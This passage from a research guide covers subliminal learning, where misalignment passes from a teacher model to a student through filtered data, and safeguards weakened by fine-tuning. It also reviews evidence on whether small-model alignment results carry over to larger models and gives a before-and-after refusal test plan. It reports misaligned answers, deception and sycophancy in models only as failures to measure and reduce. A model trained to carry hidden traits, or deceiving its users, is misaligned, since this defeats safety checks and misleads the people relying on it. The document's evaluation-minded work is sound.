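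Misalignment also passed from teacher to student in this way. The team took a GPT-4.1 teacher that was broadly misaligned after training on insecure code, and removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A student trained on the filtered output still gave misaligned answers almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers. When the student was trained instead on the teacher's correct solutions to school maths problems, which another model had also screened for signs of misalignment, the rate was about 8%.

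The effect generally requires a teacher and a student that started from the same parameters. A simplified version of the team's mathematical argument shows why. Let d be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait. For any input, this changes the teacher's output by about Jd, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each parameter. A student that starts from the same parameters and learns to match this output, with squared error as the loss, takes a step proportional to JᵀJd. The overlap between that step and d is

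dᵀJᵀJd = ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

so the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it, but never away, whatever the input is about. A student with different parameters has a different J, and the argument no longer holds. It also covers only one small step, so it doesn't predict how strong the trait will be after full training.

Subliminal learning is fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B but not in Llama 3.1. It depended on the LoRA rank, which sets how many parameters the added matrices have, and it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system message. One Qwen student, trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, named wolves in 50.4% of answers with the system message from its training and in 12.9% with an empty one.

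The paper's title is an overstatement, because Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier that didn't use LoRA. Their strongest results for chat models come from OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the method that service uses, so outsiders can't tell whether LoRA explains those results too.

Subliminal learning poses little risk to researchers who use Alpaca's data, because the teacher that wrote the answers is an OpenAI model and the student is a Llama model. The risk is greater when researchers train a model on the filtered output of a modified copy of itself, which is a common way to make reasoning data. They should test the teacher for unwanted traits before training, and test the student afterwards with the system message used in training. They should also check the student for traits related to the teacher's, because *Cross-Trait Transfer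 in Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that students can pick those up too. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify such traits from the student's LoRA matrices alone, which would help when nobody has kept the training data.

### Documenting and publishing the result

The post-training checklist also applies to derived models. The safety scores before and after tuning matter most, and the researcher should report them for every seed. If these scores are missing, the model card should say that the parent model's safety results may no longer apply.

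The researcher also has to decide whether anyone needs the weights. If the paper claims that a dataset improves instruction following, the data, code and scores may be enough, because repeating 200 steps of LoRA takes little compute. If the claim is about this particular model's internals, others need its exact parameters, which they can reconstruct from the parent model and the LoRA matrices. For Llama 3.1 8B with the settings used by Cao and colleagues, the matrices contain about 13.6 million numbers and take up 27 MB, compared with 16 GB for the whole model. Publishing only the matrices also makes clear which parent model was used, since users have to download it separately.

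Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open models have already been tuned specifically to remove safeguards, so a model whose refusals were weakened by accident probably doesn't help determined attackers much. The bigger danger is that someone builds a public service on such a model and assumes that it refuses the same requests as the original model. Each further modification makes it harder to say who is responsible for any harm.

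The researcher can try to restore the refusals, for instance by adding some to the training data, and then repeat the tests. If that fails, a prominent warning may be enough for a small research model. The case for withholding a model is stronger if someone has deliberately made it misaligned, or trained it on private records that it might reproduce. Cao and colleagues published their code, probes and scores but withheld the models' answers to harmful requests.

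### Do findings on small models hold for the strongest ones?

Most of these experiments use models far weaker than the best ones, but there are strong practical reasons to use them. Some safety research needs direct access to the weights, as *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes, and small models are cheap enough to train with several seeds and proper controls. In science more broadly, 78% of the foundation models that researchers adopted across half a million papers were open, according to *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025).

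Some evidence also suggests that results from small models carry over to larger ones. *Position* (2025), which argues that companies should release small relatives of their closed models, cites experiments in which researchers found steering directions in models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters and translated them for much larger models. The translated directions usually performed within 5% to 10% of those found in the large models themselves.

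*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the broadest test. The team had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and making up facts, in open models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes on one GPU and couldn't use a stronger model's answers. The team rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general ability.

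For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untuned model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also held when the team applied selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, though these were still small. The team had used this benchmark to select those methods, so the better evidence comes from separate audits in which another model held conversations designed to provoke each failure. The tuned models did better in almost all of these audits, at both sizes.

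Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint reached 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This shows that automated search can work on a very capable model, but not that findings from small models transfer, because Sonnet 5 developed the data on the large model itself and optimised for the same kind of audit the team used to measure success.

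A more direct test had a disappointing result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, studied how to train a strong model with labels from a weaker one. They measured success as

(trained model − weak model) / (model trained on correct labels − weak model)

where each term is an accuracy, so 1 means that the weak labels did no harm. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model supervising a 4-billion one, one of the methods their agents found scored 0.78. When the team tried this method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, it added 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The team suspects that it drew out the large model's own judgments badly. One failed attempt with one method can't settle the general question, but it shows that a large gain in a small model can disappear.

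The side effects of tuning don't vary consistently with model size. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment nearly absent in weaker models and most common in GPT-4.1, so tests on small models could badly underestimate it. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size. Within Qwen3, tuning on instruction data weakened refusals less in the 32B model than in the 8B model.

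*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that some quantities, such as the loss after pretraining, scale predictably, but others don't. Small models also can't show failures that arise only in long tasks they can't do. Small models are good for establishing that an effect exists and finding its cause, but they are a poor guide to its size in a much stronger model. Testing several families and sizes helps, but claims about the strongest models need a test on one of them.

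### A before-and-after test plan

1. **Set the limit.** Before training, decide how large a drop in the refusal rate would matter, and choose the number of prompts to match.
2. **Test the original model.** Use harmful requests, harmless requests that sound similar, a broad set of ordinary questions, and a few ability benchmarks.
3. **Train at least three copies** with different seeds. If possible, train a control on the same prompts with answers from another source.
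4. **Repeat the tests** with the same prompts, template, sampling settings and software. Also try the system message and answer format from the training data.
5. **Check the grading.** Use two judge models and read a sample of the answers, especially those on which the judges disagree.
6. **Report every copy separately**, then decide whether to publish the weights.

For the first step, let b be the share of prompts that only the original model refuses and c the share that only the tuned model refuses. The refusal rate then falls by b − c. For a 90% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, the number of prompts is roughly

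n ≈ (1.96 + 1.28)² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

Suppose the original model refuses 95% of harmful requests, and the tuned model newly refuses 1% of them. For a fall to 90%, b is 6%, so n = 10.5 × 0.07 / 0.05², or about 294. Using different prompts for the two models would take many more:

| Refusal rate before and after | Same prompts for both models | Different prompts, per model |
|---|---|---|
| 95% and 92% | 584 | 1,413 |
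| 95% and 90% | 294 | 578 |
| 95% and 85% | 126 | 184 |

About 300 harmful requests are enough to detect a 5-point drop in one tuned copy. Because results vary widely between seeds, a team that has tested 300 prompts on one copy will learn more by training another copy with a different seed than by writing 300 more prompts.
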